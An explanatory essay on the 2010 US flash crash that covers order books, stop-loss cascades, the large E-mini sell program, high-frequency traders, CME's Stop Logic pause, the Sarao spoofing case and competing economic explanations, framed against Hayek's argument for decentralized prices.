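# Market Speed and the 2010 Flash Crash: What Machine-Speed Trading Shows About Decentralized Order

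## How electronic markets work and what adjustment speed means

On a stock exchange, thousands of traders each post the prices at which they will buy or sell shares, and the exchange's computers match buyers with sellers. No official sets the price of a share, yet on an ordinary day it costs nearly the same wherever it trades. This coordinated pattern of prices and trades is a decentralized order, meaning that it arises from separate decisions without central direction. Since the 2000s, algorithms have done most of the trading on large exchanges, and they act faster than people can follow.

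On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the pattern broke down in the United States for some minutes. Shares of the consulting company Accenture stood at $41.01 at 2:40 p.m. (all times here are US Eastern). Minutes later, 19 trades of 100 shares each went through at a penny a share, the company's chief financial officer told a regulators' committee in testimony reported in Financial Planning's *Accenture CFO on Flash Crash*. Sellers received $19 for about $78,000 worth of stock. Within seconds the price was back near $40. Staff of the CFTC, which oversees US futures markets, and the SEC, which oversees US securities markets, counted more than 200 securities that traded at almost nothing, including those of large companies (*Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, 2010). This was a flash crash, a very fast, deep price fall that largely reverses within minutes. To explain how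 an arrangement that usually keeps prices in line could produce one, we start with how orders meet.

### The order book

An exchange keeps a limit order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders ranked by price and then by time of arrival. A limit order states the worst price its owner will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody on the other side will trade at that price. A market order has no such limit. It trades at once at the best price available, so its owner can be fairly sure of a trade and cannot be sure of the price. Here is a small book for an imaginary share:

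| Price | Waiting buy orders (shares) | Waiting sell orders (shares) |
|---|---|---|
| $40.05 | | 600 |
| $40.03 | | 400 |
| $40.02 | | 200 |
| $40.00 | 300 | |
| $39.99 | 500 | |
| $39.98 | 400 | |
| $39.90 | 200 | |
| $39.50 | 100 | |
| $0.01 | 1,000 | |

The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best waiting buy price and the best waiting sell price, is two cents here. Anyone who bought a share and immediately sold it would lose that much. Depth is the quantity of waiting orders at or near the current price. Here, 300 shares are wanted at the best buy price and 1,200 within two cents of it. A narrow spread and large depth are the usual signs of liquidity, the ability to trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much.

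A market order to sell 100 shares changes almost nothing. The seller gets $40.00 a share from the buyer who joined the queue at that price first. Now suppose someone sends a market order to sell 1,400 shares. The first 300 sell at $40.00, the next 500 at $39.99, then 400 at $39.98 and the last 200 at $39.90. The seller averages almost $39.98, close to the original best price. The next seller will do much worse, because the best remaining buy order is for 100 shares at $39.50. The spread has grown from two cents to 52, even though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

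A stop-loss order, which is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a chosen level, can turn this gap into a collapse. Investors use these orders to protect gains or limit losses. Suppose an investor with 300 shares has set the level at $39.95. The trade at $39.90 triggers the order, which becomes a market order and sells 100 shares at $39.50 and the other 200 at one cent each. If other investors have set slightly lower levels, each forced sale triggers the next. The CFTC and SEC staff listed such a chain reaction among the possible reasons why some shares fell so much further than the market.

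This example leaves out the arrival of new orders. A share worth $40 is a bargain at $39.50, and in a working market somebody notices and posts a buy order. The outcome therefore depends on whether new buy orders arrive as fast as sales use up the old ones. Buy orders can fall behind even when trading is heavy. In the half hour around the 2010 crash, the futures contract where it began traded at about ten times its usual volume while its order book grew thin.

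### Who fills the book, and what ties prices together

Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the spread. In the book above, a market maker who buys at $40.00 and sells at $40.02 makes two cents a share. Between the two trades, the firm risks a loss because it owns shares whose price may fall. Market makers therefore keep their holdings small, and when prices move sharply they have good reason to quote a wider spread or leave the market.

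The rules did not stop them from leaving. In 2010 US stock exchanges generally required registered market makers to display a buy price and a sell price at all times, but did not specify what those prices had to be. A firm that wanted no more shares could offer to buy at a cent. Traders call this a stub quote, and it accounts for the last row of the table. An earlier rule had required quotes "reasonably related to the prevailing market", but the exchanges asked the SEC to delete it, arguing that competition among automated traders had made it pointless.

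High-frequency traders (HFTs) are firms whose algorithms trade very often, hold small positions briefly and compete on speed. The label has no settled definition, but CFTC and SEC staff described firms that rent space for their computers next to the exchange's (co-location), cancel many of their orders moments after sending them, and try to end the day with almost no position. A single firm could make more than a million trades a day. Many HFTs also act as market makers, but the two groups can trade differently. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied account-level records from 3 to 6 May 2010 and divided short-term middlemen into two groups by how much they traded. Those who traded less, labelled Market Makers, tended to buy in the same second that prices fell. Those who traded most, labelled High Frequency Traders, tended to buy as prices rose, which fits with their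 reacting to signals slightly sooner than everyone else.

Automation has spread well beyond such firms. India's National Stock Exchange is the world's third-largest share market by number of trades, according to NSE's *Market Pulse July 2026* (2026). Algorithms handle over half of its share trading, and Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* reports that their share has quadrupled in a decade. Orders from co-located computers alone made up a record 43.4% of share turnover in the first part of the financial year that began in April 2026, according to *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026). The figures for Western markets are older. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* cites estimates from 2022 that algorithms handle 60 to 73% of US share trading, 40 to 50% of European share trading and more than 70% of futures trading. All these figures except the co-location one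 include slow algorithms, such as a broker's program that splits a pension fund's large order into small pieces over several hours, so they give only an upper limit on high-frequency trading.

The same investment often trades in several forms at once. For example, an investor who wants to bet on or against large US companies can trade the shares of the 500 companies in the S&P 500 index, a futures contract on the index, or a fund that tracks it. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date at a price fixed today. The E-mini, introduced in 1997, is a futures contract on the S&P 500. One contract is worth $50 times the index, and the two sides settle in cash at expiry. It trades only on one electronic system, run by the Chicago exchange group CME, where nobody has a duty to quote prices. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange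 like those of a company. The best known, with the ticker SPY, tracks the S&P 500.

Arbitrage keeps the prices of the E-mini, SPY and the 500 underlying shares in step. Suppose the E-mini stands at 1,150 and SPY, which trades at about a tenth of the index, stands at $115.00, ignoring small adjustments for interest and dividends. A large sale pushes the E-mini down to 1,144. An arbitrageur buys the futures and sells SPY, which raises the futures price and lowers SPY's until the gap is too small to profit from. If SPY is now cheap relative to the 500 shares, someone else buys SPY and sells the shares. In this way, a sale of futures in Chicago lowers the share prices of individual companies, even if no one particularly wanted to sell those shares.

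On most days, arbitrage between futures and stocks is useful because it connects sellers of futures with buyers in the stock market, spreading the selling pressure over many more order books. But arbitrage only keeps prices consistent with one another, and consistent prices can all be too low. When selling pressure is larger than the buyers in any of these markets can absorb, the same trades spread the disruption from one market to the next.

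### Hayek's case for decentralized order

The classic argument for trusting decentralized markets is Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning. Hayek starts from the premise that the knowledge an economy runs on does not exist in any one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine stands idle. Such facts change daily and are lost when turned into statistics, so no central board could collect them in usable form. The people on the spot therefore have to make the decisions, but they know little about the rest of the economy and need a way to learn how their choices fit with everyone else's.

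Hayek argued that prices coordinate people's decisions. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, its price rises. Users economize or switch to substitutes, the prices of those substitutes rise too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows what caused it. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that lets producers watch a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials.

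Traders can profit by correcting mistakes in prices. If the price of tin differs between two ports by more than the cost of freight, a merchant can buy it in the cheaper port and sell it in the other, which narrows the gap. Hayek listed the arbitrageur among those who perform "eminently useful functions", and objected to the habit of treating gains from better communications or transport as almost dishonest. A high-frequency trading firm with a faster cable could defend its profits with the same argument.

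Hayek claimed only that people "move in the right direction", not that their adjustments are perfect, so a wrong price on one afternoon does not refute him. A stronger objection would be a case in which each trader's adjustment pushed the next trader further in the wrong direction, and the small order book above shows how that could happen. Users of tin need not know why its price rose, since they should use less of it whatever the cause. The investor with the stop-loss order also reacts to a price without knowing the cause, but here the cause matters. Bad news about the company is a reason to sell, but a 1,400-share sale by somebody who needs cash is not, and selling because of it adds a second error to the first. The profit motive can still correct the price, provided that someone can tell the two cases apart and has the money and time to buy before the next forced sale.

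Hayek hardly treats time as a difficulty in the essay. He called the economic problem one of "rapid adaptation to changes in the particular circumstances of time and place", which makes speed a virtue. But the adjustments he had in mind were deliberate, "made every day in the light of circumstances not known the day before". A merchant who shipped tin to the wrong port could find out and think again before most other people had acted on the mistake.

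### Three comparisons of speed

Adjustment speed is how fast traders change orders and prices in response to new information or to each other. Whether a speed counts as high depends on what it is compared with, and people arguing about fast markets often switch between three comparisons.

Traders can respond much faster than new information arrives. Facts about companies and economies come in over hours, days and months, as when a mine floods, a government struggles with its debts or a company reports its quarterly results. Computers now handle the response to such results almost entirely, according to Business Standard's *Trading with machine*, an editorial on the Indian market. Hayek's argument supports this kind of speed, because people who act on out-of-date prices make bad decisions. But the benefit of extra speed shrinks quickly. A factory that orders tin once a week gains nothing if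 the price is right a thousandth of a second sooner. On 6 May 2010, US shares changed hands more than 17 million times between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m., or over 4,700 times a second. New facts about the companies cannot have arrived at anything like that rate, so most of those trades must have been responses to other orders and prices.

Traders can also be fast or slow relative to each other. These differences can be as small as microseconds, or millionths of a second, and only the sequence of arrival matters. The earliest order at a given price trades first, and the fastest trader can hit an outdated quote before its owner cancels it, a practice called latency arbitrage. Latency is the delay between an event and the arrival of a trader's response at the exchange. If every firm halved its latency, the firms would still arrive in the same sequence, and the factory would be no better off.

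In a crash, the most important difference in speed is between traders and the people who supervise them. Human correction is action by traders, exchange staff or regulators that stops, reverses or repairs a market failure. A person needs about a quarter of a second, or 250,000 microseconds, to react to a signal, and much longer to decide whether a falling price is an error. In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange had a procedure that switched a share from automatic to manual trading after a sharp price move, until a designated market maker set a new price. CFTC and SEC staff reported that this often took a fraction of a second but could take a minute or more in a volatile market. The exchanges held conference calls to agree on which trades to cancel. Kirilenko and colleagues investigated the crash using E-mini records that gave the time of each trade only to the nearest second, with a serial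 number to show the order within it.

Accenture's best buy price fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, between 2:47:47 and 2:47:54 p.m., and the penny trades were over by 2:48:01. Anyone who took a minute to step in could only have canceled trades, because the price had already recovered. A safeguard had to be automatic to act within those seconds, and people had to choose its terms in advance. The E-mini had such a safeguard. When the next trades threatened to set off a cascade of stop-loss orders, a program stopped trading for five seconds, which is a very long time for an algorithm but barely long enough for a person to read the screen.

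## What happened on 6 May 2010, minute by minute

Investors were nervous well before the crash began. The Greek government was struggling with its debts, and violence had broken out in the streets of Athens the day before. US share prices had been rising for more than a year. Bryan Durkin, CME's chief operating officer, recalled a year later in his speech *Flash Crash Conference* that many traders had begun to look for a fall. On 6 May, investors moved money into safer assets and the price of insurance against a Greek default went up. Even so, CFTC and SEC staff described the early trading as a "significant, but not extraordinary, down day".

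Staff of the two agencies issued the official account of what followed, a 104-page report, on 30 September 2010. The report drew on early results from Kirilenko and colleagues, who quote its narrative at length. It begins with a market in which price swings were unusually large and the number of waiting orders was falling. Few people dispute its sequence of events, but economists and the exchange disagree about how much each step mattered.

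### The sell program

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The report did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The company wanted to protect its large stock holdings against a fall in the market. By selling index futures, it could keep its shares, and if the market fell, the gain on the futures would offset the loss on the shares. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year, although this firm and others had made hedges of similar size before.

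A single market order for 75,000 contracts would have run through every waiting buy order. The company therefore used an algorithm that split the sale into hundreds of small orders. The algorithm's target was to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The target would be 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands, and 3,600 after a minute in which 40,000 did.

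Traders commonly use rules of this kind to limit a large order's effect on the price, as Durkin pointed out. On an ordinary day, heavy trading means that many people are buying, so a large seller can sell more without pushing the price down. Volume is a proxy for willing buyers, much as the price of tin is a proxy for news about mines in Hayek's example. The company left out two common safeguards. A minimum price would have stopped the sales once the market fell below it. A fixed schedule, such as 75,000 contracts spread evenly over three hours, would have limited sales to about 400 contracts a minute regardless of volume.

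In the 36 minutes that began at 2:32, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, so the same 9% meant nearly eight times as many contracts.

The program's own sales counted toward the volume that determined how much it sold next, but how much extra selling this caused depended on how quickly other traders passed the contracts on. Suppose the program sells 900 contracts to people who keep them. Those sales add 900 to the volume, so the program sells an extra 81 in the next minute, then about seven more, and the effect dies out. If the buyers resell instead, and each contract changes hands five times within the minute, the original 900 contracts add 4,500 to the volume and the program sells an extra 405. Each contract would have to change hands about 11 times a minute for the program's sales to keep themselves going without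 any other trading.

### Who bought the contracts

At first the market absorbed the selling. Some of the buyers were investors who meant to hold the contracts, whom the report calls fundamental buyers, but there were too few of them. By Kirilenko and colleagues' count, in the minutes before the crash such investors came to want to sell about 30,000 more contracts than they wanted to buy, and other traders had to hold the difference.

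High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts from the sell program, but they had little capacity to hold them. The 16 accounts that the study classes as High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days it covers. The slower and much more numerous Market Makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups' combined maximum was less than a tenth of the size of the sell program.

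Traders whose holdings varied more, many of them probably arbitrageurs, bought most of the remaining contracts. The arbitrageurs could take on larger positions because they were selling SPY, or shares of the companies in the index, while buying the futures. Those sales protected them if the market fell further, but also spread the selling pressure from the fund company's hedge, placed entirely in Chicago, to stock exchanges in and around New York.

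From the start of 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini and SPY each fell by about 3%. By then, high-frequency traders had begun to sell what they had bought. Shortly before the E-mini reached its low, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, meaning they filled waiting buy orders instead of posting an offer and waiting for a buyer. They were now competing with the fund company for the same few buyers, and the price dropped further as they sold. The Market Makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the fall ended.

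With few lasting buyers left, the high-frequency traders increasingly traded with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The official report compares this to hot potato. If one firm buys 50 contracts and sells them to a second firm, which sells them to a third, the two resales add 100 contracts to the volume, but the same 50 still need a lasting owner. Over the whole of 6 May, however, the 16 high-frequency accounts made up 28.6% of E-mini volume, less than their 34.2% share over the three days before.

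These figures show why volume was a poor measure of demand. If 27,000 contracts were 49% of the total, about 55,000 changed hands in those 14 seconds. At 9% of volume, the rule would call for selling about 5,000 more contracts in response to this trading alone. Yet the high-frequency traders, who did about half of the trading, had bought only about 200 contracts net. The 5,000 figure illustrates the rule and is not a record of what the program sold in the next minute. The report gives the program's actual sales only for a longer period, about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or roughly 2,600 a minute.

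### The last half second

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting in the E-mini, less than 1% of the buy-side depth at the start of the day. About fifty times as many contracts had changed hands in the 14 seconds of hot-potato trading, so the high volume was a misleading guide to how easy it was to sell.

The most detailed account of the next moment comes from *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), which CME's chief executive gave to a regulators' committee in June. Several traders together sold 1,100 contracts, and the price fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. These sales were about 0.02% of the 5.7 million contracts that traded that day. The last six points of the fall took five milliseconds, as stop-loss orders for about 400 contracts went through. For most of that hour the bid-ask spread had been a quarter of a point, the E-mini's smallest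 price step, but it now widened to 6.5 points for a fraction of a millisecond.

The E-mini stood at 1,056, its low for the day, down 5.1% since 2:32. With hardly any buy orders left, the next stop-loss orders could have pushed it much lower within a few milliseconds.

### Five seconds without trades

At that point, CME's computers halted trading through Stop Logic, the exchange's safeguard against this kind of cascade. Stop Logic worked in three steps.

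In the first test, the system checked how far the price would move if the latest trade set off a series of stop-loss orders. For the E-mini, the limit was six points in either direction. Stop-loss orders had just pushed the price down by that same amount, which suggests that the system let the cascade run to the limit and blocked the rest.

The exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, then entered what CME calls a reserve state. Traders could still send, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded. CME had preset the pause at five seconds for the E-mini and up to 20 seconds for some other contracts. In the continuous trading that had emptied the book, each new buy order met a seller almost at once and disappeared. During the pause, buy orders could build up, and sellers could reconsider and withdraw. A firm could also bid at these prices without worrying that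 the next sale, a few milliseconds later, would leave it with a loss.

Trading restarted with an auction, the same procedure CME used to open the market each day. The auction set a single starting price from the orders that had collected, so nobody could gain during the auction by reaching the waiting orders first. CME's records normally mark which side of a trade was aggressive, but in this auction they mark both sides as passive. Continuous trading resumed after the auction.

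The market reopened at 2:45:33 with a price of 1,056.75, three-quarters of a point above the low. Within three minutes it had climbed to 1,097. By 3:08 it was 6.4% above the low and roughly back to its level before the plunge.

The fund company kept selling through the first part of this recovery. Its program finished at about 2:51 and, as Durkin noted, sold more contracts in the rally than in the fall. If it completed all 75,000 contracts, it sold about 40,000 in under six minutes, or roughly 7,000 a minute. The price therefore rose while the program was selling more than twice as fast as before. The recovery cannot have come from an end to that selling, so far more buyers must have arrived or other sellers must have left.

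It is harder to tell how much the pause contributed to the recovery. CME Group (2010) stated that the pause had brought in badly needed orders, "ultimately leading to the market rally". The exchange was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim, since the E-mini stopped falling in the same second that the pause began. SPY had no such pause and turned at almost the same moment, as one would expect if arbitrageurs were following the E-mini. However, prices had fallen so far that bargain hunters might have bought anyway after a further drop of a few points, and we cannot tell from one afternoon what would have happened without the pause.

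Stop Logic had already stopped trading in the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008. CME still relies on short automatic pauses, some of which now cover related markets. Under the current rules, which CME Group's *Velocity Logic* sets out, a trigger in the main stock index future briefly suspends matching in the whole group of equity futures and in the options linked to them.

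### The collapse in single shares and funds

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 600 points in the five minutes after 2:42, which left it almost 1,000 points down on the day. SPY turned upward along with the E-mini, but its spread widened sharply. At the height of the disruption, SPY's price moved over a range up to five times as wide as the E-mini's, according to Donohue.

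Most securities stayed close to the wider market, with about 86% reaching lows less than 10% below their 2:40 prices. The other 14% fell further, and some kept falling long after futures had started to recover. Donohue's statement gives exact times for three large companies, and when the New York Stock Exchange switched each company's shares from automatic to slower, manual trading.

| | Lowest price | Time of low | NYSE slowed trading |
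|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini | 1,056 points | 2:45:28 | (does not trade there) |
| 3M | $67.98 | 2:45:47 | 2:50:36 |
| Procter & Gamble | $39.37 | 2:47:15 | 2:45:52 |
| Accenture | $0.01 | 2:47:54 | 2:46:10 |

Accenture fell to one cent almost two and a half minutes after the E-mini's low, while futures were rallying. The drop came from problems in the order books of particular shares. News about the economy or the general level of share prices cannot explain it, because the market as a whole was already recovering.

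Donohue blamed the lack of common rules across exchanges. When the NYSE slowed trading in a share, brokers' systems sent sell orders to other exchanges, which carried on at full speed with fewer buy orders waiting. This fits Procter & Gamble and Accenture, which both reached their lows after the NYSE had slowed trading in them, but not 3M, which by Donohue's own times reached its low almost five minutes before the NYSE stepped in. Others told CFTC and SEC staff that the slower trading had helped because it gave buy orders time to collect.

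Some shares fell to a cent in much the same way as the imaginary share in the earlier order book. Stop-loss orders, many of them from small investors, used up the last real buy orders and reached the market makers' stub quotes.

Market makers did not expect to trade at these prices, but an exchange's computer processes stub quotes like any other quotes. When a market order to sell arrived and a stub quote was the best bid available, the computer matched the two. It also matched market orders to buy with stub quotes to sell, and a few shares traded at prices as high as $100,000.

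The E-mini had protection against this that most shares lacked. CME automatically attached a price limit to every market order and stop-loss order, so a sell order would wait once no buyers remained within its limit, instead of trading all the way down to a cent. Together with Stop Logic, these limits help explain why the futures market, where the plunge began, had none of the absurd prices seen in shares.

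The sellers at stub prices included more than frightened small investors. About 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 were short sales, in which the seller does not yet own the shares, and the share rose to about 90% in the next five minutes. Some of these sellers may have been betting on a further fall. Others may have been dealers handling customers' orders, since a dealer can sell shares in the market before buying them from the customer. The preliminary figures do not separate the two groups.

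Exchange-traded funds made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more, although a fund that holds a basket of shares ought to be steadier than a single company's stock. Most of these collapses came after the sharp fall in the wider market. Bond funds generally avoided them, which suggests that the trouble spread from the stock market and that the funds' design was not the only cause.

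A failure in the links between exchanges may have made things worse for these funds. US rules normally required an exchange to pass an order on to another exchange that was showing a better price. Under an exception known as self-help, it did not have to do so if the other exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond. In the minutes before 2:40, two exchanges used this exception against NYSE Arca, the home exchange of almost all US exchange-traded funds. A sell order that arrived at either exchange could then miss the buyers waiting at Arca. In their preliminary report, staff of the two agencies listed this as a possible cause but had not yet measured its effect.

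Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Many of these trades came from the orders of small investors. By 3:08 most securities were back at ordinary prices. A person whose stop-loss order had sold a $40 share for a few cents no longer owned it when the price recovered, and had to wait until that evening for the exchanges to decide which trades to cancel.

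## The competing explanations of the crash

Economists have found no news that could explain a 5% fall in the E-mini that reversed within half an hour, so they look for causes inside the market. Timing helps distinguish triggers from amplifiers. A trigger must come before the steep fall that began at about 2:41 p.m., and without it the fall would probably not have happened. An amplifier only has to deepen the fall once it has started.

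### The sell program

CFTC and SEC staff named the sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts as the trigger. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they argued that the selling program kept sending orders as volume rose, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed the earlier ones.

Account records support the staff's view. In a 2014 draft of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues added up the trades of investors whose holdings changed substantially over the day. Between 2:32 and the pause at 2:45, the sellers among them sold 83,599 contracts net and the buyers bought 49,665. The gap of about 34,000 is close to what the program sold in the same minutes, so the program was large compared with the imbalance. Subtracting its sales would leave these investors' buying and selling roughly equal, but this doesn't show that the two would have matched without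 the program, since some of the buyers came because the price was falling.

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades were disruptive. Its statement, quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, pointed out that the company accounted for about 1% of the day's E-mini volume and that the price rallied while it was still selling. The 1% figure is a poor guide to the trades' effect, because much of the day's volume came from short-term traders passing contracts among themselves. The rally is a better argument, since it shows the market could absorb such sales once enough investors wanted to buy. Between the pause and 3:08, long-term buyers bought 110,369 contracts net, almost exactly what long-term sellers sold. But the program could have done serious harm a few minutes earlier, when such buyers were scarce.

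In *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days after the crash and months before the official report, CME Group suggested that the trouble came from stock exchanges with differing rules and safeguards. It noted that it had not needed to cancel any trades in stock index futures. This explanation fits the late collapse of Accenture and other individual shares, but it does not explain why the E-mini fell. CME Group also reported that futures slightly led SPY on the way down, and took this as a sign that futures prices were, as usual, reflecting new information first. Since there was no news to reflect, the lead suggests that the selling pressure started in futures.

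The data company Nanex argued that the program never sent marketable orders, which are priced to trade at once. If so, the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, and somebody else must have pushed the price down. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) provides the best evidence against this, using the seller's own trading data. Kirilenko and colleagues quote its finding that half of the program's sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, so Nanex was wrong about at least half of them.

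It is harder to explain how a sale of this size could have had such a large effect. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) compares five crashes for which the amount sold is public. It estimates how far each sale should have moved the price, using data on about 400,000 trades by institutions in US stocks. The model treats a day in a very active market as equivalent to many days in a quiet one, so selling 5% of a day's volume has a much larger effect in index futures than in a single share. Even so, the model predicts that Waddell & Reed's sale would lower the price by 0.61%, but the actual fall was 5.12%. It also implies that sales this large happen several times a year, and hardly any of them cause a crash.

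Kyle and Obizhaeva suspect that the speed of selling explains the difference. In 1929, when brokers and banks spread forced sales over several weeks, prices fell 25%, about half as much as the model predicts. In October 1987, a rapid sale that the press attributed to George Soros came with a 22% fall, compared with a predicted 6% or so, and prices recovered within minutes. Five cases cannot prove this, but Waddell & Reed's history supports it. CFTC and SEC staff found that the firm had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. If the program triggered the crash, its speed probably made it dangerous, and that speed came from a rule tied to how fast other traders were trading.

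### High-frequency traders

Many people blamed HFTs. In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary contributor to the day's volatility. Kirilenko and colleagues tested the narrower claim that HFTs behaved differently during the crash than they normally do.

The four economists' records covered over 15,000 accounts and showed which of the two orders in each trade was already in the book. The E-mini has no official market makers, so the economists classified accounts by how they traded on the three days before the crash. To count as a short-term middleman, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of those days. Its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of its volume, and its holdings during the day had to stay close to its end-of-day position. About 200 accounts met these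 criteria. Sixteen of them were classed as High Frequency Traders, and each traded about 30 times as often as a Market Maker. Accounts kept these labels on 6 May even if they traded differently that day.

For each second, the economists compared the change in each group's holdings with the price change in that second and in the 20 seconds before. The table shows the estimated change in each group's holdings during a second when the price fell one tick (a quarter of a point), compared with a second when the price did not move.

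| | Ordinary trading | During the crash | During the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | sold 31 contracts | sold 33 | bought 9 |
| Market Makers | bought 15 contracts | bought 1 | bought 1 |

High Frequency Traders sold into falling prices during the crash, as they did on ordinary days. Only one of their 21 price responses in the model changed significantly as the E-mini fell. The slower Market Makers, by contrast, nearly stopped buying in the same second as a fall and sold about 11 contracts in the next second, although they made up for this over the following seconds.

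The study gives no sign that High Frequency Traders set off the crash by suddenly changing their behavior, but it cannot show that they behaved exactly as usual. Its model accounts for only about 2% of the second-by-second variation in their holdings, and the crash lasted less than 14 minutes, so a change of a dozen contracts per tick in either direction could have gone undetected. Their behavior clearly did change in the recovery, when they sold as prices rose.

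Traders can deepen a fall without changing their behavior if the order book has become thinner. On these four days, an average of about 500 contracts were waiting at the best price. Selling 31 contracts after a one-tick fall uses up about 6% of such a queue, and the price will probably hold. If only 50 contracts are waiting, the same sale uses up more than 60% of them, which makes another fall more likely, and that fall prompts another sale.

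The 2014 draft describes a related practice. Suppose 100 contracts are left at the best buy price of 1,000 points. High Frequency Traders see that the queue is about to run out, sell to everyone in it, and immediately offer to buy at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy back the 100 contracts a tick lower and make $1,250 between them. The price drops a few milliseconds sooner than it would have anyway, and the slower traders in the queue have just bought at the old price. The trading records fit this description. On 3 to 5 May, High Frequency Traders did 34% of all aggressive selling, but 55% of the aggressive selling in the last 100 contracts before a price drop.

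These small pushes up and down largely cancel out in a calm market, but mostly go the same way when selling is one-sided. They were also more frequent on 6 May, when the E-mini had more than three times as many such price drops as on an average day earlier that week. But High Frequency Traders' share of the last 100 contracts fell to 39% that day, while Opportunistic Traders, a broad group that probably included many arbitrageurs, raised theirs from 21% to 34%. Blaming only the 16 accounts would therefore miss many other traders who were doing the same thing.

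CME defended HFTs by saying that the most active of them had bought about as much as they sold. This is true, but it would also be true if they were passing contracts around without holding them. In the 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that HFTs did not cause the crash but made it worse. In the 2017 version, they wrote more cautiously that HFTs' sale of about 2,000 contracts just before the pause "coincided with" further large price falls. Prices and holdings influence each other, so second-by-second data cannot easily show which moved first. On this evidence, the speed of HFTs worsened the crash but did not start it.

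### Spoofing and the case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply can post large sell orders a few ticks above the market price, where they are unlikely to trade. Other traders see what looks like a crowd of sellers and lower their own prices. The spoofer then buys and cancels the sell orders. Peterson (2015) explains in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* that electronic trading makes this easier because the order book shows only the total at each price and not who placed the orders. In a trading pit, people would soon refuse to deal with someone who did not honor his quotes.

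The authorities alleged that Sarao's orders on 6 May were worth $170 million to over $200 million. For a time, they made up 20 to 29% of all the sell orders in the E-mini's book and almost equaled all the buy orders.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, tested whether sell orders like Sarao's could have moved the price so far. They tracked the ten best price levels on each side of the E-mini's order book, millisecond by millisecond. Sell orders heavily outnumbered buy orders in the half hour before the crash, but mainly from the fifth price level outward, and the same thing had happened on several days in late April and early May without a crash. They then measured, over 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, whether an excess of sell orders predicted a lower price five seconds later. Adding 2,400 contracts to the sell side at levels four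 to seven, as Sarao allegedly did, lowered the price by about 0.0001%. Repeated every five seconds for an hour, that effect would still add up to less than 0.1%.

An average over mostly ordinary days may not describe one afternoon when the market was fragile. The same problem affects Peterson's argument that Sarao cannot have triggered the crash because he usually made less than one tick per contract. The 1,100 contracts sold just before the pause moved the E-mini by more than 1%, which a sale of that size would not have done that morning. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can now disprove the possibility that algorithms were watching the deeper levels of the book and other traders left the market as a result. They are more confident that Sarao could not have foreseen the crash.

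Britain extradited Sarao, who pleaded guilty in a Chicago court in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. In January 2020 the judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. The plea established that he had deceived other traders, but not that he had caused the crash. If his orders did contribute, they sent a false signal that the speed of other traders' algorithms amplified.

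### Broken arbitrage and scattered trading

Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the crash became so deep because arbitrage between markets failed. Menkveld explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that when arbitrageurs stop linking futures to SPY and individual shares, a seller in one market can reach only the buyers there. The two economists tracked how far prices for the same investment differed between trading venues. These differences became unusually wide shortly before prices collapsed, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 hardest-hit shares in the S&P 500.

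In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that Waddell & Reed lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, roughly 2 to 6% of the value of its sale, because it could not reach buyers outside the futures market. When the price gap was widest, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY.

But the breakdown came too late to be the trigger. Menkveld and Yueshen date it to about 2:44:27, according to Aldrich and colleagues, and by then the E-mini had been falling steeply for more than three minutes. The breakdown could have deepened the fall in its last minute. Menkveld and Yueshen call the evidence "suggestive" in their published abstract, which seems right, since a violent fall could itself drive arbitrageurs away.

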